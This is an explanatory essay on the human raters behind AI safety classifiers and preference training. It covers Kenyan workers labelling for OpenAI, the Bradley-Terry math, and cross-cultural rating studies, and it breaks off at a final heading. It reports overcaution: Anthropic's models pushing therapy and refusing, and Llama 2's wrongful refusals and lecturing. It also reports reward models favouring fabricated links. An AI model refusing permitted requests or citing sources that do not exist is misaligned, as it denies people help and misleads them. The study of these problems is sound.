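Three employees said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while the company put the figure at 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. At 250 passages a shift, a worker would have had just over two minutes for each, and at 70, nearly eight. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which most people could not read in two minutes. If the employees are right, some labels may reflect a quick skim more than the worker's judgement of what is harmful.

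All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. One said he had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

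In March 2022, a worker labelling an explicit story in which a character is raped but later begins to reciprocate asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Without a reply, she would have had to rely on her own judgement, so her values could have entered the data. Under the published 2022 scheme, however, both legal erotica and depictions of illegal sex count as undesired sexual content. If OpenAI used the same scheme here, her judgement could have changed only the violence label.

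By then the project was ending. In February 2022 Sama had started a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered 1,400 for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it stopped the pilot at once and cancelled its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI called it a miscommunication, and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Four employees remembered their managers saying that Sama was ending the work because of TIME's investigation into its moderation for Facebook, published on 14 February. Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues three days later that the company would be winding down the OpenAI work.

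Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months early, and OpenAI never paid the full $200,000. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker said of the meeting where they heard the news, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families." In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop all text and content moderation work.

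OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers' labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which eventually became part of ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic text from the training data of tools like ChatGPT. Neither use involves teaching the language model to refuse. No study has measured how the labels affected ChatGPT's values, or compared them with another pool's labels for the same passages. The case therefore doesn't show that the workers' values ended up in ChatGPT's refusals.

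Sama's labels may also have gone into the classifier that Markov and colleagues described in August 2022. The dates fit, but the paper mentions only unnamed "data vendors". Perrigo later told CJR (*Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, 2023) that Sama was the only outsourcing firm known to have done this work for ChatGPT. Other firms may have done it without anyone reporting it.

### Who labels for newer classifiers

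Several newer classifiers rely on small teams of Americans. About twelve people labelled Nvidia's dataset over three months, according to *AEGIS* (2024). All lived in the United States. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering, and they volunteered knowing that the material could be toxic. They did much the same kind of work as Sama's teams but were a very different group.

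IBM hired its raters through a vendor called DataForce. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 people, all living in American states and all but one with a college degree. Three people independently labelled each pair of a prompt and an answer, starting with 7,000 pairs. The instructions listed six kinds of harm, but also told raters to mark as unsafe anything that was "unsafe by common-sense". That rule allows a pool's own values to affect the labels, because common sense about sex or insults differs between places. The raters agreed fairly well on most categories. For prompts, the agreement score was 0.89 for unethical behaviour and 0.73 for attempts to manipulate the AI system. High agreement among people from one country does not show whether people elsewhere would agree with them.

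Another approach is to mix the pool on purpose. Between 20 and 30 long-term raters from several regions labelled *GuardZoo*, a set of examples for testing safety classifiers, to try to get culturally balanced judgements. According to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), all the raters had to study the same categories and pass an exam, and auditors checked new labels every day. This shared training and auditing may remove most of the regional variety from the labels.

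Some developers reuse existing labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier trained on WildGuardTrain, a dataset published in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already labelled the dataset's prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and the newer GPT-4.1 then sorted the unsafe texts into categories such as violence or hate.

Models supply most of the labels for other classifiers too. For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba labelled texts by a vote among its models and used a small set of human labels as a check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 1.2 million examples generated from written rules.

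OpenAI now uses human labels to train both traditional classifiers and a model that reads the policy directly. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples because it never receives the rules. An internal tool called Safety Reasoner instead reads the current policy along with each text and reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. Staff can change what it blocks by rewriting the policy, and they often start with strict rules when they release a model and adjust them later.

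Classifiers trained on labels are still in use. OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of the reasoning approach, and reasoning about every text would be slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant texts, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. If the labels used to train a small classifier lead it to miss some kind of self-harm message, Safety Reasoner won't apply the policy to that message.

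## How preference rankings become a reward and a way of answering

A harm label describes a single text, so a classifier can learn from it directly. A preference ranking records only that raters preferred one answer to another, so developers have to turn many such choices into a score for each answer. They usually do this with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which does not account for two groups of raters wanting different things.

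### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a hidden score. If *d* is the score of answer X minus the score of answer Y, the probability that a rater prefers X is

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

The logistic function converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had a free choice of zero point, and they shifted their scores so that replies written by their contractors averaged zero.

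For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by log(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is now the winner's score minus the loser's. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the winner one point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner one point lower. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as possible.

The resulting scores can predict a workforce's choices well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities from Anthropic's reward models with raters' choices. The two matched closely for models trained only on helpfulness, while models trained on both helpfulness and harm were slightly underconfident.

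A good prediction of the average can hide a lot of disagreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that each answer has a single score and that annotators don't differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the formula is usually taken to mean that one item really is better and evaluators sometimes fail to spot it, especially when the two are close. On that reading, a 60–40 split means that X is slightly better than Y. The same split could equally mean that one group strongly prefers X and another mildly prefers Y.

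### When two groups disagree

Suppose X is the joke about the priest and the collection plate, and Y is the milder one about long sermons. One group of raters prefers X 80% of the time, and another prefers it 40% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, X wins 60% of the comparisons. The average penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals this pooled rate, so the reward model learns to score X ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above Y. It would score X about 1.39 above Y if trained only on the first group's labels, and about 0.41 below Y if trained only on the second's.

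If the first group supplies a share *w* of the labels, the pooled rate is 0.4 + 0.4*w*. When *w* is less than a quarter, this rate falls below 50% and the gap changes sign. This can happen without any annotator changing their mind, if the developer buys more labels from the second group or the second group works faster.

Differences in working speed can be large. About half of Anthropic's 30 or so regular raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They took on more work, and per-task pay encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. If the two halves had disagreed as in the joke example, with the Upwork raters preferring X, their 15–20% of the labels would have been too few to keep X ahead.

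A small group of annotators can determine the reward on one subject. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn one pattern for jokes and another for medical questions. If one group ranks most of the jokes, the reward for jokes will mostly reflect that group's taste, even if it supplies only a tenth of all the labels.

Developers cannot recover the groups from the pooled choices alone. If 60% of the choices favour X, the annotators could be two groups that prefer X 80% and 40% of the time, or a single group whose members all prefer it 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identification needs rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI had such rankings for InstructGPT, but split them into pairs to compute the training loss.

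*MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single score with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation, with weights that depend on the prompt. It cites earlier findings that a single reward function systematically underfits a varied population. When groups disagree, their shares of the labels determine whose preference an ordinary reward model favours, and the final score does not show that they disagreed.

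### From scores to answers

In RLHF, a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much the scores change the language model. The smaller the penalty's weight, usually written β, the more a given gap in scores changes the model's answers. If training reached its optimum, the odds of the model giving X rather than Y would equal the starting odds multiplied by *e* to the power *d*/β, where *d* is X's score minus Y's. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this relationship.

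Suppose the starting model tells the two jokes equally often. With β at 1 and a gap of 0.41, the trained model tells the collection-plate joke 60% of the time, exactly the raters' pooled rate. With β at 0.1 and the same gap, it tells that joke 98% of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes with the first group's share of the labels when β is 0.1.

| First group's share of labels | Raters' choices for X | Score gap | Trained model's choices for X |
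|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

A modest majority among the raters thus leads the model to give the preferred answer almost every time. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues used an even weaker penalty, with β set to 0.02, and Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and suspected that they might not need the penalty at all. Training stops well short of the optimum, so real models do not become as one-sided as these values would imply. Still, RLHF pushes models towards the higher-scoring answer rather than towards reproducing the raters' range of opinion.

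DPO gives the same result without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by dividing the answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the frozen starting copy, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by β. The Bradley-Terry penalty is applied to the difference between two answers' scores. For the two jokes, the optimum is the same as in the table, so switching from RLHF to DPO does not separate the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions variants of DPO that explicitly model a mixture of annotators.

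Heavy training also teaches a model accidental features of the data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons at random and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models to score well on one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Both halves came from the same workforce, so differences between groups did not cause the divergence. Researchers who compare models trained on two rater pools would have to show a larger difference than this.

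### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI used Upwork and Scale AI to recruit the roughly 40 people whose rankings trained InstructGPT. To screen candidates, researchers had them flag sensitive text (anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings) and rank answers, then compared both sets of judgements with their own. Researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they could comfortably identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team that could collectively recognise many kinds of offence.

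The cutoffs were about 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 for the written replies. This procedure favoured people who already judged answers much as OpenAI's researchers did, but the chosen contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The held-out labellers, who only checked the finished models, came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. By this measure, screening did not produce an unusually uniform pool.

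Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. By ethnicity, 52.6% identified as Southeast Asian, 31.6% as white, 15.8% as Latinx, 10.5% as Black and 5.3% as East Asian; some chose more than one. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for about 5% each.

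The 52.6% is the share of labellers who identified as ethnically Southeast Asian, not the share from Southeast Asian countries. The only Southeast Asian nationality in the results is Filipino, at 22%. The ethnicity results have no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian". Ouyang and colleagues say their labellers mostly live in the United States or Southeast Asia, but their published survey results cover nationality, not residence.

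The survey's nineteen respondents are too few to give precise percentages, and they may differ from the people who didn't answer. But they show that Filipinos and Bangladeshis were among the people whose rankings taught OpenAI's models how to answer, at around the time the company was buying harm labels from Kenya. This is enough to rule out a simple division in which poor countries supply harm labels and Americans supply preferences.

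The contractors' own sense of what was offensive had limited influence on InstructGPT. OpenAI had chosen them partly for their sensitivity to harmful text, then told them during training to put helpfulness first. The resulting models usually followed harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps their greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. This behaviour is a very poor guide to the contractors' values.

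The prompts also limited the contractors' influence. Only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company picked from a waiting list for most of the project. OpenAI had started the list with its own employees, which biased the group of customers towards those employees' networks. The researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

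### Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom than InstructGPT's raters had. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and selected regular workers by the quality of their writing, not by how they ranked answers. Raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If raters' own values enter a model through rankings, they are more likely to appear in Anthropic's models than in InstructGPT.

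The company collected two separate sets of comparisons, about 118,000 for helpfulness and about 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for advice or gave it a task, then chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse one in training.

Anthropic only partly divided the two jobs between different workers. It gave its most important tasks to the regular group of about 30, while a larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and mainly on provoking harmful responses. But Anthropic also sent the regular workers advice on how to trick the model into behaving badly.

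*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 people, all based in the United States, supplied the harm comparisons, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Most could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 to $19 an hour, while Upwork workers received $20. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the harm data mostly reflected a small fraction of the workers.

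The two groups differed somewhat in age and race, according to a survey. Of the 28 regular workers who answered, 46% were under 35 and none were 55 or older, compared with 25% and 16% of the 115 others. White people made up 68% of the regular workers and 82% of the others. Some of these differences could be chance, since only 28 regular workers answered. Many workers in both groups also came from the same American platform, so the data cannot show what would happen if the two kinds of comparison came from different countries.

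Workers could also choose to switch between the tasks. Anthropic warned them about upsetting material and frequently invited them to move to helpfulness work. The people who stayed on the harm task may have been less easily upset, or more interested in getting harmful responses from the model.

Reward models trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they systematically preferred the wrong reply. A reward model trained on both sets could handle each kind of conversation, and larger networks were less sensitive to the proportions of the two. Unlike the groups in the example of the two jokes, who disagree about the same pair, Anthropic's raters were mostly answering different questions about different conversations, so a large enough network could learn both sets of preferences.

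At one stage, Anthropic's models became far too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace the problem to the task raters were given. Because raters had picked the worse reply, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request. "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and scored well. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have raters choose the best reply in future.

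The helpfulness rankings were also flawed because raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that lying was not helpful. Presumably few raters value broken links, so they were probably not checking them. Even so, the reward model could learn to favour replies that appeared to cite a source.

### Llama 2's separate rewards

In 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons under separate guidelines for the two tasks. For the safety task, raters wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour and chose the safest reply. Meta told the people writing example replies to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on problematic prompts, whereas OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training.

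Raters also said how much better the winning answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model was trained to score answers further apart when raters considered them very different. A group that readily chose "significantly better" would therefore affect the scores more than a more reserved group with the same preferences. Anthropic's interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues only dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

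During RLHF, each Llama 2 answer had a safety score and a helpfulness score, and one of them was used as the reward. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Suppose a user asks for a joke about Catholics and Meta has not tagged the prompt. If a joke about the collection plate had a safety score of 0.3, its reward would be its helpfulness score, which is based on the helpfulness raters' judgments. If its safety score were 0.1, or if Meta had tagged the prompt, those judgments would not affect the reward.

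Of the three projects, Llama 2 therefore comes closest to giving separate groups control over separate layers of behaviour. If different people had supplied the two kinds of comparison, one group would have controlled how the model answered risky requests and the other how it answered ordinary ones. But Meta's separate guidelines show only that there were two tasks, not that different people did them.

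Meta also trained the helpfulness model partly on safety comparisons, and made helpfulness data a tenth of the safety model's training mixture. It trained the safety model on Anthropic's harm comparisons too, so the judgements of Anthropic's American crowdworkers helped to shape another company's chatbot. In tests on safety comparisons, the safety model picked the raters' choice 64.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the helpfulness model, at 62.8%. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model picked the raters' choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

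Meta excluded some disagreement from the safety model's training data. Raters marked which answer they preferred and whether each answer was safe, and Meta left out every comparison in which they had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer the safer answer. If a rater considered the collection-plate joke unsafe but still better than a dull safe answer, that preference would have had no effect on the reward.

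Meta then varied the amount of safety data while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. As safety data increased from none to about 100,000 examples, wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, wrongful refusals stayed at or below 0.05%.

The extra safety data also changed the model's tone. When asked for insults for a comedy roast, the version trained without safety data wrote them. The version trained with a quarter of the data objected, then offered milder jokes, and the versions trained with half or all of it refused. In another test, the prompt cast the model as a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained with all the safety data declined and lectured the user about being respectful. A developer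 can therefore change both tone and refusals by using more of the same safety labels, without hiring new annotators.

Meta found that different annotation platforms and vendors led to "markedly different downstream model performance". This finding concerns replies that people wrote for instruction tuning, not rankings, and Meta treated the differences as a reason to check data quality. It is evidence that changing the vendor can change the model, but not that the vendors' workers held different values.

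## How far rater groups differ in judging harm

To test whether rater pools judge harm differently, researchers need people from several groups to label the same material, and they need to know each rater's background. Few datasets include this information. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched the papers of major AI conferences and followed the citations of well-known safety datasets. Out of 1,062 candidate records, they found eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender.

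Of the eight datasets, DICES and PRISM contain ratings of chatbot conversations, and D3CODE contains ratings of how offensive online comments are. CREHate and NLPositionality cover hate speech, and a dataset that Saakyan and colleagues call Severity records how upsetting people find 66 kinds of harmful content. DIVE and CulturalFrames cover AI-generated images.

Earlier analyses of these datasets mostly looked at country and demographics separately, so a gap between two countries might have come from one having younger raters. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed all eight datasets with the same method to test whether culture still mattered after accounting for rater demographics.

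### Separating a group from its members

Simply comparing two countries' average ratings can mislead. If each person rates 40 comments, one very strict Egyptian supplies 40 high ratings, which are better evidence about that person than about Egypt. A multilevel model deals with this by giving every rater and every item an adjustment of their own:

*H*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + *c*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *H*ᵢⱼ is the rating that rater *i* gives item *j*, and β₀ is the baseline average. *c*ᵢ is a shift shared by everyone in the rater's cultural zone, *u*ᵢ is how much stricter the rater is than others in that zone, *v*ⱼ is how much more harmful people find the item than the average item, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. For yes-or-no labels, the same terms predict the log-odds of a "harmful" label instead of a score.

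Suppose the average rating is 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and people rate the collection-plate joke 0.5 higher than the average item. A rater comes from a zone whose members rate everything 0.3 higher than average, but she rates 0.4 lower than others in her zone. The model predicts that she will give the joke 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether culture matters by fitting the model with and without the zone term. If zones explain part of why some raters are stricter than others, adding the term shrinks the variance of *u*, the unexplained differences between raters.

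The zones come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which two political scientists made using data from the World Values Survey. It places countries on two scales, one running from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and political participation. Neighbouring countries can fall into different zones, and the Philippines is in the Latin American zone.

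Cultural zone significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets and cut the variance between raters by an average of 5.1%. Age, gender and ethnicity (where recorded) also helped in six datasets, though not the same six, and cut the variance by an average of 5.2%.

| Dataset | Material | Raters | Cut in variance from cultural zone | Cut in variance from demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
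| CulturalFrames | AI-made images | 379 | 18.4% | 4.4% (not significant) |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| D3CODE | Online comments | 4,309 | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| DIVE | AI-made images | 636 | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 505 | 1.7% (not significant) | 10.5% (not significant) |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
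| CREHate | Possible hate speech | 1,039 | 0.4% (not significant) | 5.6% |

Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture drops considerably, to about 3.2%. CulturalFrames is also the weakest evidence about differences between raters, because raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. A difference between zones could therefore come from the images as well as the raters.

Culture and demographics partly overlap. When the model already included demographics, adding cultural zone still improved predictions in six datasets and cut the remaining variance between raters by an average of 4.6%. The six now included CREHate but no longer included DIVE. Everyone in DIVE lived in Britain or the United States, and Saakyan and colleagues assigned zones by country of birth, so a rater's ethnicity probably provided much of the same information as their zone. NLPositionality showed no significant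 effect in any of these tests, but 97% of its raters came from a single zone.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the eight. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries through an online survey panel, with at least 500 from each of eight regions. Everyone reported reading English well. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the 40 were plainly harmless and served as checks, and the researchers removed anyone who failed them.

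The comments were chosen to divide people, so the regions would probably differ less on a random sample of text. Half had mid-range toxicity scores in an older dataset, the range where raters had disagreed most, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

The same team's first analysis of the data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), scored ratings from 0 to 4. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", a group of East and South-East Asian countries including China (both 0.80). The widest gap between regions was therefore 0.39 points. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but with thousands of raters even a small gap can be statistically significant.

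Individual countries differed more than regions did. Average ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. The Chinese raters were unusual in age, with more than two-thirds between 30 and 50, but the regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

The 2026 reanalysis produced similar results. Compared with raters in English-speaking countries, those in the African-Islamic zone rated comments 0.30 points higher and those in Latin America 0.29 points higher. Ratings were 0.16 points higher in Protestant Europe, 0.15 higher in West and South Asia, and 0.19 lower in the Confucian zone.

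Regional disagreement over a particular comment doesn't simply follow wealth. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The combined label was "offensive" in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America, and "not offensive" in Western Europe, Oceania, the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa.

The effect of gender also varied with culture. Women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men in English-speaking countries, but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Saakyan and colleagues found such an interaction only in D3CODE, possibly because it is the only dataset that balanced age and gender within each zone. A mostly female pool could therefore be stricter or more lenient than a mostly male one, depending on its culture.

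Some of the regional differences may come from how well raters understood the comments. Raters could say they did not understand a comment, and people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. All the comments were in English, so people in Vietnam are unlikely to have understood them better than people in Canada. Some raters may have guessed instead of admitting they were unsure.

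### American and Indian raters

DICES is closer to the work that AI companies pay for. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 173 people, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, rate 990 conversations from earlier work at Google in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which applied multilevel models to the data, describes the raters as paid contractors.

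Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, whereas most labelling projects collect three to five per item. Raters answered 24 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The team discarded the work of 13 raters who showed signs of poor quality, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

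Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed 306 of these conversations, which experts had also graded for severity. The odds of an Indian rater calling a conversation unsafe were about 2.9 times those of an American rater. Converted into probabilities, their estimates for a typical rater and a typical conversation are as follows.

| Experts' grade | American rater says unsafe | Indian rater says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
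| Benign | 11% | 27% |
| Debatable | 28% | 53% |
| Extreme | 30% | 55% |

For the debatable and extreme conversations, the two percentages fall on either side of 50%, so a majority vote would tend to label such a conversation unsafe in India and safe in the United States.

The direction of this difference is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 5.8. When the model also includes ethnicity, age and gender, the estimate rises to about 6, with an interval from under 2 to about 21. The Indian raters were all of one ethnicity, so the model can separate the effect of country from that of ethnicity only by comparing them with the Asian raters in the American pool.

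Age mattered about as much as country. The odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about 3.6 times as high for raters from Generation X and older as for millennials. But in D3CODE, people over 50 rated comments as slightly less offensive than those under 30 did, so older raters are not always stricter.

Pools can differ by annotation platform as well as by country and demographics. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) also studied safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and found significant differences both between platforms and between regions. This matters to developers because they choose a vendor as well as a country.

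A second part of DICES comes closest to comparing labour tiers. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 unreliable raters, 104 Americans remained, all of whom had rated the same 350 conversations. Google's in-house safety experts also labelled these conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%.

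The gap is large for two groups working for the same company on the same texts. But the experts also oversee Google's safety evaluations and define the guidelines its raters follow, so they may have flagged more conversations because they knew the policy better, not because they had different values.

### Texts that only one group considers unsafe

The zone term in the multilevel model describes how strict a group is overall, and a developer can offset that strictness with a different threshold. Saakyan and colleagues compared judgements of individual items to look for disagreement about which texts are worse.

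They divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants: secular or traditional, combined with survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. If *k* of a quadrant's *n* raters had said "unsafe", they described the true share with a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution and took the probability *P* that this share exceeds one half. The quadrant's score for the item is then

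*S* = *P* × (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × …

where *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the same probabilities for the other quadrants. The score is the probability that this quadrant alone would consider the item unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant scored above 0.5.

One comment in D3CODE attacked the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. The first group's *P*, based on those votes alone, is 0.98, far above the cutoff, and the second's is 0.002.

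Across the six datasets that allowed the comparison, an average of about 10% of all rated items, not just the harmful ones, were culturally sensitive. In the four larger datasets, the rate was between 10.9% and 13.9%. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a developer who hired nobody from the relevant quadrant would wrongly pass these items as safe.

Each group objected to some items that the other did not. In DICES, 107 conversations were considered unsafe only by the Indian raters, and 23 only by the American raters. In D3CODE, 289 comments drew objections only from raters in countries that emphasise traditional and survival values. Another 126 drew objections only from raters in countries that emphasise secular and self-expression values, although this second group was more lenient on average. If the groups differed only in strictness, the more lenient one should rarely be alone in objecting.

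Chance accounts for some of these items, however. The method accepts a quadrant with as few as three raters. If six people from a population evenly split over a comment were divided at random into two groups of three, the method would call the comment culturally sensitive about 22% of the time by chance alone. This is close to a worst case, because most of the actual groups were larger and many items are not evenly split, but D3CODE's researchers deliberately picked comments that divide people.

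The estimate also depends heavily on the cutoffs. If a quadrant has to score above 0.7 instead of 0.5, the share of culturally sensitive items falls from about 10% to about 3%, so a range of 3% to 10% is a fairer summary than 10% alone. For D3CODE, any rating above "not offensive at all" counted as unsafe, which makes objections more common than a stricter definition would.

Hiring raters from the missing quadrant might not correct the labels, since the other raters could outvote them if the majority decides. Saakyan and colleagues warn that letting any one group's objection decide could lead to censorship and to models that refuse too much.

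On D3CODE, none of the four small language models tested was consistently better at predicting each quadrant's judgements than answering "unsafe" every time. Two of them did somewhat better at picking out culturally sensitive comments after special training. The best had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for calling every comment sensitive. Larger models might do better at both tasks.

### Individuals differ more than groups

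Where raters live explains little of their disagreement. In their 2023 analysis, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. In the 2026 model of the same data, two randomly chosen people from the same zone differ in strictness by about 0.7 points on average, while the widest gap between zones, African-Islamic and Confucian, is about 0.5 points.

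Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters' individual habits or moral values predicted safety labels better than their demographics did. They study cultural groups anyway because measuring every rater's values is expensive, and a developer can recruit by country much more easily.

D3CODE measured participants' moral values with a questionnaire about six concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Participants who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. Differences in care and purity statistically accounted for part of the gap in ratings between regions.

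This is some of the most direct evidence that raters' values affect harm labels, but the effects are small. Most of the variation between individuals remains unexplained, and much of it may not involve values, because some people avoid the ends of any rating scale and others read carelessly.

Davani and colleagues also sorted the participants into six clusters based on their answers to the moral values questionnaire, but the regions generally had more distinct perspectives than these clusters. Agreement within each region was still very low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between North Americans and people elsewhere.

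Small differences between groups can still matter to a developer, because individual differences tend to cancel out in a large pool and a shared tendency does not. If a developer drew two pools of three people at random from the same zone, the pools' average strictness would typically differ by about 0.5 points, as much as the widest gap between zones. With 30 people in each pool, the typical chance difference would fall to about 0.17 points, and a gap of 0.5 would stand out clearly. A developer therefore can't tell much about a person's labels from their country, but can use it to predict how a pool of dozens will lean.

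### Country without pay

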